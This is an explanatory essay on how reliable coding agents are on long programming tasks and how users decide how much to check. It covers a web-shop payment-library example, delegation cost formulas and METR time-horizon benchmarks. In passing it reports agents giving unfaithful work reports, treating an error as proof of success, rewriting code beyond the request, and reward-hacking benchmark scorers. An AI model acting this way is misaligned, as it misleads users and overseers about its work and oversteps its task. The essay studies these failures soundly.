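# Delegating multi-step programming tasks to language models: how reliable they are, and how their reliability changes what users check

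## What it means to hand a programming task to a language model

The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent as "something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in this way to read files, edit code, run commands and act on the results. A programmer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent works through it and returns the changed files with a short account of what it did. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples.

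The coding assistants of the early 2020s did much less, and none of their code entered a program until a person put it there. GitHub Copilot, the best known of them, suggested the next line or few lines while the programmer typed. The programmer read the suggestion and either pressed a key to accept it or kept typing. Chat assistants could write longer passages, but they only answered with text, which, according to Anthropic, users had to apply themselves.

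Users of an agent review its code after it has made the changes, if at all, and they have more to review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that users of older tools checked single suggestions, while users of agents may have to understand changes across many files, monitor work in progress and answer requests for approval. The tasks are also longer. Most are multi-step tasks, which need many dependent actions, so an early mistake can spoil everything built on it.

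### One job, from instruction to report

Suppose a small web shop that sells kitchenware takes payments through a library, a package of ready-made code from a payment company. The company is about to withdraw that library in favour of a new one. A programmer who knows the shop would need about two hours to make the switch. The work is dull and spread across the checkout page, the order records, the staff's refund screen and a nightly bookkeeping script, which all depend on the old library. The programmer opens the project folder, starts an agent and types one instruction: "Replace the payment library, keep checkout and refunds working as they do now, and run the tests."

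*Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of 2026 course slides from UT Austin, separates three layers of software: the model, which chooses the next step; the harness, which routes the model's requests to tools; and the operating system, which runs the commands. The model produces only text, so nothing on the disk changes until the harness carries out a request.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle. The harness combines the user's instruction, some standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final message, which ends the turn and returns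 control to the user. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

In the web shop the turn might go as follows:

1. The agent searches the project for the old library's name, finds it in nine files and opens them. It also reads the new library's documentation.
2. It writes a plan: swap the package, then change the checkout page, the order records, the refund screen and the nightly script.
3. It edits the nine files.
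4. It runs the shop's tests, which are small programs that call the code and compare the result with the expected one. Six of 140 fail.
5. It reads the error messages, finds that the new library counts money in cents where the old one used euros, and corrects the conversion.
6. It runs the tests again. All of them pass.
7. It reports that it has replaced the library in nine files, that checkout and refunds work as before and that all tests pass.

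The programmer may have been at lunch the whole time. She could also have stayed to watch and interrupted the agent at any point. Depending on the settings, she might have had to answer permission prompts, in which the agent asks the user to approve a single action. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a manual mode, in which the agent asks before it edits files or runs commands, and an automatic mode, in which a separate classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones without asking the user. In recent versions, terminal sessions start in automatic mode by default.

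The harness saves a copy of each file before an edit, so the user can undo file changes, but it cannot undo anything the agent does to a remote system such as a database or a payment service. A model can also take in only a certain amount of text at once. When a long job fills that space, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may get lost. An instruction such as "Keep refunds working as they do now" could be lost this way.

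An agent's final report can also be wrong. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers rarely follow each action, so they often rely mainly on the report to learn what changed. In one example, an agent had to repair a database with missing tables. It added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist. But the new code discarded every database command it should have run, so the user restarted the server and got the same errors.

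### How the job can fail

Visible failures are the least troublesome. Suppose the agent never works out the problem with the cents, and six tests still fail when it stops. The programmer has lost some time, but she knows the job is unfinished and can start from the error messages.

Now suppose that all the tests pass but partial refunds no longer work. The shop lets customers return one item from an order. The old library required an amount with every refund, whereas the new one refunds the whole order if the code doesn't specify an amount. The agent leaves the amount out of the code for the refund screen. The shop's tests only cover refunds of complete orders, so they still pass. A customer who returns a €12 spatula from a €90 order receives €90, and the shop may not notice until someone does the accounts.

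In Stripe's *Reading the signals*, David Benchi, who reviews payment code for the company's large customers, describes code that has correct syntax, passes its tests and logs no errors, but moves money in ways the business never chose. In one case, a shop's code handles payments that take a day or two to confirm as if they were card payments. It misses the late confirmation and refunds money the business had already earned. Benchi traces such faults to unwritten rules about how money should move, which an agent cannot apply unless someone states them.

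An agent's own checks don't always help either. In *Can AI agents build real Stripe integrations?*, Liang and Ho asked agents to upgrade Stripe's library without changing what the program did, a task similar to the web shop's job. Some agents tested the result with a customer number that did not exist, got an error message, and took the error as a sign that everything worked. In a more successful run, the agent created proper test data first.

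An agent can also do more than the programmer asked. While it has the order records open, it might rewrite the module that sends confirmation e-mails and update four unrelated packages. These changes may be harmless, or even improvements, but the programmer now has to read perhaps 1,100 changed lines instead of 200, including the refund call with the missing amount. The UT Austin slides describe one way this happens: the agent starts the session by criticizing the existing code, then uses that criticism to justify rewriting it.

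An agent can do more than it was asked without leaving any mark in the code. It could read the file that holds the shop's secret payment keys, or delete customer records during a test, and the list of changed lines would look the same. Wu and colleagues therefore treat reviewing code and approving actions as separate kinds of checking, and a user who is careful with one may not be careful with the other.

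### Capability and reliability

Capability is whether an agent can do a job at all, and the web shop's job looks within reach in late 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models Liang and Ho tested, averaged 92% on four payment jobs that covered both the server and the pages customers see. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress among public models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes half the time. This horizon had been doubling about every four months, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), though models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding.

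Reliability concerns whether the agent succeeds each time, and whether anyone can tell when it has not. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people, and divide reliability into four properties:

- Consistency is the degree to which the same task gives the same outcome when the agent runs it again. If ten programmers gave the web shop's instruction to the same agent, would all ten get working refunds? One measure is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts.
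- Robustness is whether performance holds up under small disturbances, such as a reworded instruction or a payment server that fails to answer.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence tracks its success. If it does, a remark like "I am unsure about partial refunds" tells the programmer where to look.
- Safety, in their narrow sense, is a limit on how bad the consequences are when the agent does fail. A misplaced button and a week of wrong refunds are both failures.

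*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability to the list for systems that act on the outside world. A programmer can restore a file in seconds, but it will be harder for the shop to get its €78 back from the customer.

Capability doesn't guarantee any of these properties. Rabanser and colleagues note that a highly capable system can be unreliable, and that a less capable one can be very reliable within its limits. An average success rate doesn't show the difference. Suppose two agents each replace the payment library correctly in 90 shops out of 100. The first fails only in the ten shops that allow partial refunds, while the second fails in ten shops at random. A user who knows the first agent's pattern can test partial refunds and skip most of the other checks. A user of the second agent has to check every job in full or accept a one-in-ten chance of a fault.

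A success rate is the share of attempts that meet a stated standard, so it also means little unless the reader knows the standard. The standard might be that the tests pass, that a reviewer accepts the change, or that the agent needs no human help. In the shop example, the code passes its tests but overpays customers, so whether it counts as a success depends on which standard is used.

### Trust, reliance and checking

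When the programmer comes back from lunch, she finds the agent's report on her screen. Verification is whatever she then does to find out whether the work is right. She might read the changed lines, run the tests herself, or order three items in a test copy of the shop and return one. According to the UT Austin slides, approving a plan and accepting a result are separate decisions, and people tend to skip the second because they liked the plan. The slides recommend choosing the evidence that will decide whether to accept the result before the edits begin. Here that could be a refund of exactly €12 for a returned spatula.

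If the programmer puts the new code live without fully checking it, she relies on the agent. Reliance is a behaviour, unlike trust, which is an attitude. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the expectation that a machine or person will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Trust and reliance often go together, but not always. The programmer might distrust the agent and still release its work because the old library stops working at midnight, or trust it completely and still read every line because her employer insists. Lee and See treat trust as one of several influences on reliance, alongside workload and people's confidence in their own skill. Asking programmers how much they trust an agent is therefore a poor substitute for watching what they check.

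Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Trusting a system more than its abilities warrant (overtrust) invites misuse, where people rely on automation they should have questioned. Trusting it too little (distrust) leads to disuse, where people turn down help that would have served them well. Calibration can also be more or less specific. A programmer who trusts the agent with the checkout page but doubts it on refunds may be better placed than one who has a single opinion of it, even if that opinion is accurate on average.

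Complacency means monitoring automation less than its failure rate and the harm from a failure warrant. Calling a user complacent therefore requires a judgment about how much checking would have been right. A quick glance is sensible if the agent only changed the colour of a button. It is complacent if the agent changed code that pays out money, unless failures are so rare that a closer look isn't worth the time.

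Automation bias is a different lapse, in which a person follows an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence herself. Suppose the programmer opens the refund code, notices that the call has no amount, and briefly doubts it. Then she remembers the line in the report about refunds working as before, and moves on. She was paying attention, but she trusted the report over the code. Psychologists call this an error of commission. In an error of omission, she doesn't think to look for a problem with partial refunds because the report doesn't mention one. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) observe that researchers had typically studied complacency and automation bias separately, and they propose a joint explanation based on attention. Both complacency and automation bias can lead to an undetected failure, a delegated task that went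 wrong and that the user accepted as done.

We need to know both how reliable coding agents are and how their reliability changes what users trust and check, because what reaches the shop's customers depends on the agent and the checker together. In an invented example, an agent fails in 20 jobs out of 100 and its wary user catches 16 of the failures, so four reach customers. A better agent fails in only five, but its user has seen a long run of good work, no longer opens the refund code, and catches only one, so four still reach customers. She has saved many hours of checking, but the customers have gained nothing from an agent that fails a quarter as often. We need evidence to know whether real users check less as agents improve, and by how much. One bad refund in the first week might instead leave a programmer rereading every line for months, including the work the agent does well.

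## When handing over a task pays: error rates, checking costs and missed failures

Delegating a task takes the programmer time even when it goes well, because she has to write the instructions and check the result. When it goes badly, she has to redo the work, or her company has to deal with a fault she missed. Simple formulas can show how reliable an agent must be for delegation to be worthwhile, and when it makes sense to stop checking. They all require an estimate of how often the agent succeeds, which is harder to get than it seems.

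### Long jobs as chains of steps

The simplest way to estimate an agent's chance of finishing a job is to assume that every step must succeed, and that each does so independently with probability p. The chance of completing n steps is then p^n. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has about an even chance of completing 70 of them. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to show that the chance of success falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At 99.9% per step, the agent has an even chance of completing about 693 steps. This gain of less than one percentage point would barely show on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent take on a job about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

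The formula p^n assumes that a single mistake ruins the job, but coding agents often repair their mistakes. In the web shop, the agent mixed up cents and euros, saw six tests fail and corrected the conversion. If an agent repairs nine in ten of its errors, the share of steps that leave a lasting fault falls from one in 100 to one in 1,000, and the chance of completing 70 steps without one rises from 49% to 93%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found newer models much better than an early GPT-4 agent at changing course after a mistake instead of repeating the failed action. But agents still struggled where they got no clear feedback. The web shop agent got none about the missing refund amount, because no test covers partial refunds. The formula is therefore probably most accurate for errors that tests don't catch.

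Mistakes also cluster in certain jobs. An agent might make no errors in nine jobs out of ten but get only 90% of steps right in the tenth, perhaps because that job uses an unusual database. It would still average 99% per step, but it would complete about 90% of its 70-step jobs, rather than the 49% expected if every step had an independent 1% chance of error.

Real agents show some of this clustering. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the research organisation METR describes running GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks that take a skilled human between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance of success on every task, hardly any would have had the same result on every run.

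Within a single job, one error can also make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers, then naming one word per turn and asking for the running total. The task needed no planning, and all but the smallest models nearly always got the first turn right. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make a mistake by turn 15. The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier turns to include a chosen share of wrong answers. The more wrong answers it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Using a larger model reduced the loss of accuracy from a long record, but not the loss from errors in it.

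"Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Coding agents now usually run on such models, but I would be cautious about concluding from this result that the problem is solved.

The thinking models in the experiment did not refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why wrong answers did no harm. A coding agent can't ignore its earlier work, because its later code has to run with the files it has already changed.

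### Half-lives and their rivals

It is hard to count the steps in a real job, such as replacing a payment library. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, instead measures a job by the time a human would need for it. In his model, an agent has the same risk of failing, called the hazard, in every minute of that human time. Its success rate therefore falls exponentially as jobs get longer, and its half-life is its 50% time horizon, the job length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of two hours completes half of its two-hour jobs and a quarter of its four-hour jobs.

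The model also predicts horizons at stricter success rates. The 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)), and the 99% horizon should be about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon (0.0145 times).

In August 2025 METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 137 minutes. From that figure, Ord's model predicts horizons of 44 minutes at 80% and two minutes at 99%, but METR's estimate at 80% was about 25 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap for other language models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, where a constant hazard implies a factor of about three. Agents seemed to fail short tasks more often than Ord's model predicts.

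The 25-minute figure is uncertain, however, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 8 to 65 minutes, which includes the predicted 44. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also describes a mistake in the fitting procedure, corrected in March 2026, that had generally made 80% horizons too short. Other reasonable curves raised the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%. A later fit to GPT-5's runs in Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) implies a ratio of about 0.29, close to Ord's 0.32. Much of the apparent gap may therefore come from the fitting method.

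An alternative to the constant-hazard model lets the hazard change during a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve, whose shape parameter is 1 if the hazard is constant, below 1 if it falls and above 1 if it rises. The parameter was below 1 for every language model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. This suggests that an agent that gets through the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail as it continues. Ord withdrew his constant-hazard hypothesis because of this result in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

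Zhao's November 2026 paper shows that a falling hazard in the averaged success curve doesn't imply a falling hazard within individual jobs. Suppose every job has its own constant hazard, high for some jobs and low for others. The hard jobs lower the average success rate even at short lengths, while the easy ones keep it from dropping sharply at long lengths. The hazard then appears to fall in the averaged curve, although it is constant for every job. Ord had raised this possibility himself in a footnote to his first paper.

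Zhao looks instead at repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard is constant, an agent should succeed twice on a one-hour task about as often as it succeeds once on a two-hour task. If two successes on the one-hour task are more common than one success on the two-hour task, doubling the length does more harm than repeating the task, which suggests the hazard is rising. In METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. Five leading models in the older data set showed signs of a rising hazard, but in the newer set the result depended on whether METR had timed humans on the tasks or only estimated their times.

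A rising hazard would be consistent with earlier errors causing later ones, but Zhao points out that it could also appear if difficulty for an agent grew faster than human working time. The analysis also assumes that repeated runs are independent and that a long task behaves like a continuation of a short one.

For someone who wants to delegate, the dispute matters most at high success rates. The Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well. Hamilton found that each was the better fit for seven models. But according to Ord, the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's. He calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain".

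A job's length is also only a rough guide to its difficulty. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for an agent as a task 4.7 times longer. His 80% horizons for a randomly chosen task are far shorter than METR's. But a statistician who works with METR replied that his own model gave horizons about twice as long as METR's. A success rate read off a published curve could therefore be badly wrong for a particular job.

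### When delegation beats doing the job by hand

Suppose she has a usable estimate of p all the same. The expected cost of delegating the job is then:

expected cost = s + v + (1 − p) × [d × R + (1 − d) × L]

Here s is the time she spends on instructions and v the time she spends checking, whether or not the agent succeeds. If the agent fails, she catches the failure with probability d and redoes the work, which takes time R. If she misses it, the failure causes a loss L.

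The following numbers for the web shop are invented. Instructing the agent takes 10 minutes and checking its work takes 25. The check catches 80% of failures. Doing the job by hand takes 120 minutes, whether from the start or after a caught failure. A missed failure leads to 600 minutes of refund disputes, corrected accounts and repairs. A failure therefore adds 216 minutes on average, so if the agent succeeds with probability p, delegation takes an average of 35 + 216 × (1 − p) minutes. This is less than the 120 minutes of manual work when p exceeds about 0.61. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time, delegation takes 78 minutes on average and saves 42.

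If she skips the check, she spends only 10 minutes, but she loses the full 600 every time the model fails. Skipping takes less time on average once p exceeds about 0.935. At 95%, the job takes an average of 40 minutes without a check and 46 with one. Skipping therefore saves six minutes on average but raises the chance of a ten-hour loss from 1% to 5%.

Both thresholds depend heavily on the loss from a missed failure. With the other numbers unchanged, they move as follows:

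| Loss from a missed failure (minutes) | Delegating with a check beats manual work above | Skipping the check becomes cheaper above |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 38% success | 61% success |
| 600 | 61% success | 93.5% success |
| 2,400 | 85% success | 98.6% success |
| 6,000 | 93% success | 99.5% success |

If an agent succeeds 94% of the time, users can skip checking its work when a missed failure wastes ten hours. When a missed failure wastes a hundred hours, the agent is barely worth using, even with a check. Checking is never worthwhile if a missed failure wastes no more time than a caught one.

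The thresholds also mean that a small change in p can change behaviour abruptly. In this example, a rise in p from 93% to 94% cuts the sensible checking time from 25 minutes to none. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) derives similar jumps in a more general model, where a small change in the ability of the worker or the AI can move the worker from checked to unchecked delegation.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) applies a simpler version of the formula to professional work in many occupations. It adds the model's working time to the time an expert needs for review, then adds the time for a complete redo whenever the expert's own work was at least as good as the model's. The tasks took experts 404 minutes by hand and 109 minutes to review. GPT-5 produced its output about 90 times faster than an expert, but its work won only 39% of comparisons. With review and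 redoing included, the speed-up fell to 1.12 times.

That formula has no term for missed failures, so it assumes that review catches every failure. It is also too strict in one respect, because experts rated many of the losing outputs as usable. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that with 109 minutes of review, even flawless output from GPT-5 could make the work only 3.6 times faster. For the web shop, instructions and checking take 35 minutes, which likewise limits delegation to at most 3.4 times the speed of manual work. Once delegation reaches that limit, a better agent saves more time only if the programmer checks less.

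### How much to check, and what still gets through

A user can also shorten a check instead of dropping it. In Lijo's model, each extra minute of checking has the same chance of finding a fault that is still there. The user should stop when the expected benefit of another minute no longer justifies the time. That point depends on the chance that a fault remains, not on the chance that there was one at the start. A user who knows the agent's error rate therefore accepts work with the same small chance of a remaining fault however good the agent is, until the agent is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile.

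For the web shop, 25 minutes of checking catch 80% of failures. Under the model, the programmer should stop checking once the chance of a remaining fault falls to 3.2%. This takes about 28 minutes if the agent succeeds 80% of the time, and seven minutes if it succeeds 95% of the time. As Lijo puts it, "A better model makes the work faster, not cleaner." The result depends on the assumed search pattern, and is only approximate if the programmer stops at the first fault she finds.

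The share of all jobs that end in an undetected failure is (1 − p) × (1 − d). It was 4.0% for both agents in the earlier example, where success rose from 80% to 95% while detection fell from 80% to 20%. If detection fell to 14%, the share would be 4.3%, and the more reliable agent would leave customers slightly worse off. Above 96% success, fewer than 4% of jobs fail, so even a user who checks nothing misses fewer failures than before.

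Users can save time overall even if they catch a much smaller share of failures. In Lijo's model, with the web shop's numbers, catching 14% of failures takes a little over two minutes of checking. At 95% success, the user can then expect to lose about 39 minutes per job, half the 78 minutes for the weaker agent with the full check. Missing as many failures with the more reliable agent as with the weaker one therefore doesn't necessarily mean the user has been careless. Psychologists dispute whether it is rational to monitor automation less when it is reliable.

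When to stop checking also depends on who bears the loss. If a missed refund fault causes a loss of 600 minutes in total but only 200 of them fall on the programmer, checking is worthwhile for her only until the agent succeeds 61% of the time. For the shop as a whole, it is worthwhile until the success rate reaches 93.5%.

### Omitted costs and unknown success rates

The formula assumes manual work has no faults, which favours doing the job by hand. Suppose the programmer herself leaves a fault that takes ten hours to deal with in 5% of her jobs. Manual work then takes 150 minutes on average, including the time lost to faults, whether she does it at the start or after a failed delegation. Delegation now breaks even at 52% success instead of 61%.

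Programmers learn by doing a task themselves, which could make delegating it less worthwhile. A programmer who writes the refund code herself knows where to look the next time it changes. If she delegates every such job for a year, she may catch fewer errors and take longer to fix them, though she may also get better at instructing the agent. The formula leaves out both effects because it treats each job separately.

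It also treats d as a fixed number, although some failures are much harder to catch than others. An agent that misunderstands partial refunds may write tests based on the same misunderstanding, and those tests will pass. If better agents mainly make fewer obvious mistakes, users will catch a smaller share of failures even if they check as carefully as before. Failures can also be correlated across jobs. An agency that uses one agent to update 50 shops might put the same refund fault into all of them. The average cost per job wouldn't change, but the agency could get complaints from all 50 clients in the same week.

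A single average for L also hides rare disasters. Expert raters in *GDPval* classed roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, and a few of these can account for most of the expected loss. A user might see dozens of minor failures before the first catastrophic one.

Finally, users don't know the agent's error rate, p. Lijo calculates how much time a wrong guess wastes for a user who needs five minutes on average to find a fault. If she believes the agent errs a tenth as often as it does, she saves about 12 minutes of visible working time per job but loses 33.5 minutes overall, once the extra missed faults are counted. If she believes it errs ten times as often as it does, she loses only about seven minutes, so with these figures it is safer to overestimate the error rate than to underestimate it.

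Lijo also tested the effect of a wrong guess about the error rate by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 review AI-written financial briefs, 30% of which contained a planted error. When the prompt gave the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When it gave a rate of 3%, the model looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The model corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the error, so wrong figures got through only because it looked up less. The prompt stated the exact costs of checking and of missed errors, which people rarely know, and the experiment is not direct evidence about human users.

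Estimating p takes a lot of checking. In the web shop, the programmer can skip the check if the agent fails in fewer than 6.5% of jobs. To be 95% confident of that, she would need about 45 similar jobs in a row without a failure, all checked by a method that catches every failure. With her usual check, which catches 80% of failures, she would need about 56. Few programmers replace a payment library that often, and she would have to start counting again with a new version of the model.

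## Benchmark tests of success on long programming tasks

One programmer sees too few similar jobs to estimate an agent's success rate, but a testing organisation can run the agent on hundreds of tasks, several times each. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For long programming tasks, the most widely cited benchmark results are METR's time horizons. How far a programmer can rely on them to estimate p depends on how METR times the tasks and whether she would accept work that passes METR's automatic checks.

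### How METR measures a time horizon

METR arrives at a horizon in five steps:

1. It collects self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The set called Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 of them, which take a human anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours.
2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If three people finish in 60, 90 and 150 minutes and a fourth gives up, the task counts as 93 minutes long.
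3. It connects the model to a harness and starts six independent runs of each task. (METR's March 2026 analysis puts the usual number at eight.) Each run either passes or fails.
4. Staff look for reward hacks, in which the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task, and correct the scores.
5. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the length of the task.

The curve is logistic, an S-shape that falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. METR's analysis gives a formula that simplifies to:

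chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so two models with the same 50% horizon can have very different 80% horizons.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take humans, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

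### From one hour to 27

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, had a 50% horizon of about an hour, meaning that it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take skilled people about an hour. The horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

METR replaced the task set in January 2026. Time Horizon 1.1 has 58 more tasks than the original, and 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. On the new set, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 165 days on the old one. Since 2024, it had doubled every 89 days. Some of this apparent acceleration came from the choice of tasks. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, though neither model had changed.

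In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. By then the tasks were becoming too easy. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR discusses the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. It was about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When an agent passes nearly every task, the few long tasks it fails determine the fitted curve. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

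The update of 20 November 2026 therefore added much longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues report 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months (about 110 days). This doubling time is between the two figures from January, so the update isn't by itself evidence of a further acceleration.

METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgment. It asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were graded "borderline above the bar" on test design, up from clearly below it for models a year earlier.

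The way companies train models plausibly explains the gap. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for outputs that pass a check, so it works best where a computer can do the checking. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that the speedup may not extend to work that is harder to verify. A single job can include both kinds of work. In the web shop, a test can show that checkout still works, but someone has to decide what a partial refund should do before anyone can test it.

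### Horizons at 80% and 99%

Programmers rarely delegate a task that has an even chance of failing, so the 80% horizon is closer to what they need. The figures below for o3 and GPT-5 are METR's from 2025, compiled by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from METR's March 2026 analysis.

| Model and date of estimate | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3, 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min |
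| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | about 12 h | a little over 1 h |

The 50% horizon was about five times as long for Opus 4.6 as for GPT-5, but the 80% horizon was less than three times as long. I think this is only weak evidence that agents are taking on harder jobs much faster than they are becoming dependable, because the estimates come from different task sets and the gap between the two horizons depends on β, which METR finds hard to estimate. When METR tested how well various curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, the best one gave every model the same β. On that curve, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so both grow at the same rate.

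Much higher figures for 80% success were in circulation by November 2026. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses one of 26.7 hours, for the best models of September, to argue that such forecasts far exceed what companies see in their own work. That figure is an extrapolation from a general index of AI capability, not a METR measurement. METR's November result reaches 27 hours only at 50% success.

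METR does not publish a 99% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and makes human completion times harder to measure reliably. A few broken tasks would also distort the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, an agent that made no mistakes would score only 98%.

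Extending the existing curve doesn't give a reliable 99% horizon. The curve through Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons puts its 99% horizon at about 20 seconds, which reflects the shape of the curve more than the model's ability. The logistic formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when an agent fails a few of them, the whole fitted curve becomes shallower. METR refitted the Opus 4.6 data as if the model had passed everything under 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered record was better than the real one.

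The benchmark is therefore least informative about the high success rates that would justify skipping a check. With the web shop's numbers, skipping the check became cheaper above 93.5% success. Opus 4.6's curve reaches that level at tasks of about eight minutes, but a slightly different curve would give a very different task length.

### Uncertain human times

Every horizon depends on the human times, which are rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates its length, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four. Only five of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 had measured times.

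The main obstacle to building benchmarks with longer tasks is cost. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

Errors in the recorded task times can make horizons too long or too short. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. METR's attempt to correct for this suggests that the 50% horizons of leading models might be about 30% too long, though the error could be anywhere from zero to 60%. But METR also ignores failed human attempts, so if only the quickest people finish a hard task, its recorded time is too short. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis published on 29 November 2026 under the name ErnestScribbler,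 found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

The same reanalysis found the trend much more reliable than the individual horizons. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. For example, if every recorded time were twice the true one, every model's horizon would also be twice its true length, but the doubling time would stay the same.

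An error that grows or shrinks with task length would not cancel out in this way. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger programmers, which would make those tasks seem shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

Even a correct doubling time doesn't imply that each doubling is an equal gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks to see how a task's difficulty for an AI varies with the time it takes a human. Difficulty barely rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

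METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these modelling questions. About 15% of its tasks are public, so they could have appeared in a model's training data. Leaving out the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and the difference came almost entirely from a handful of machine-learning problems on which the model did unusually well. METR suspects the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

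### Clean tasks and newcomers

Critics also object that the tasks are unlike real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people share the chart as if it showed that AI is about to replace a large share of knowledge workers. Naam argues that a benchmark a computer can score will favour well-defined tasks over messy ones, even within programming.

METR largely agrees. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work, which often involves other people and goals that no program can score. In its original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do a professional's daily work. The open-ended tasks in the November update are partly an answer to this objection, but METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

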